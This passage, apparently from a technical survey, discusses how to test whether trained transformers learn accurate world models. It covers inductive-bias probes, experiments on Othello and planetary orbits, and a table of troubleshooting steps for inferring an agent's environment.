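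Other training methods seem to make the implied map more coherent. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 for a network that also learns to predict its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues found a smaller benefit, with scores of 0.56 for this method and 0.52 for ordinary training. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a network to predict several future turns at once improves compression and robustness to detours, though its detour test replaced only 1% of turns.

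### Testing what a model learns next

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests how a trained model generalises to new tasks. The paper's *inductive-bias probe* briefly retrains the model on many small datasets. In the simplest version, each dataset gives every true state a random label of 0 or 1. If the model has learned the states, it should give the same label to two inputs that lead to the same state, but shouldn't consistently do so for inputs that lead to different states. The probe requires retraining the model, which black-box access doesn't allow.

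In one test on the board game Othello, a transformer trained on game records scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, compared with 0.71 for an untrained one. For distinguishing different boards, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.84 for the untrained one. Without the untrained network for comparison, 0.70 might have looked like evidence of learning. The trained models tended to group boards on which the same moves were legal. Such grouping doesn't rule out an accurate map, since Beckmann and colleagues also found it in the taxi network, where it made some confusions harmless.

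Another transformer predicted simulated planetary orbits almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues retrained it to predict the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They found a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a model that received the true masses and positions.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute this failure to the transformer's design. The transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and initially treated neighbouring bins as unrelated, so it never learned an accurate map of space. With continuous coordinates and some noise during training, a transformer learned to fit ellipses to past positions, as Kepler did. When Liu and colleagues also restricted its input to the most recent positions, it developed internal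 representations of Newtonian forces. Fitting ellipses and computing forces can both predict the same orbit, so accurate predictions don't show which method a model uses.

### From symptom to next step

The table lists the likely causes of four common problems and what an investigator can do about each.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Many environments fit equally well | The queries so far don't distinguish them | Report what they have in common, then query a goal on which they disagree |
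| No environment fits | A rule or the behaviour model is wrong, the true environment is missing from the list, or no single environment explains the choices | Relax one assumption at a time, and check whether the agent acts the same way when it reaches a state by different paths |
| Estimates change between restarts or after small changes in the data | The search gets stuck, or the agent's choices hardly depend on the quantity | Compare how well the solutions fit, then search for the lowest and highest values that fit |
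| The environment fits the known choices but fails to predict new ones | The inferred dynamics only rank the original actions correctly, or the agent is incompetent under the new goals | Test competence on easier versions of the new goals, and limit the conclusions to goals where predictions succeed |
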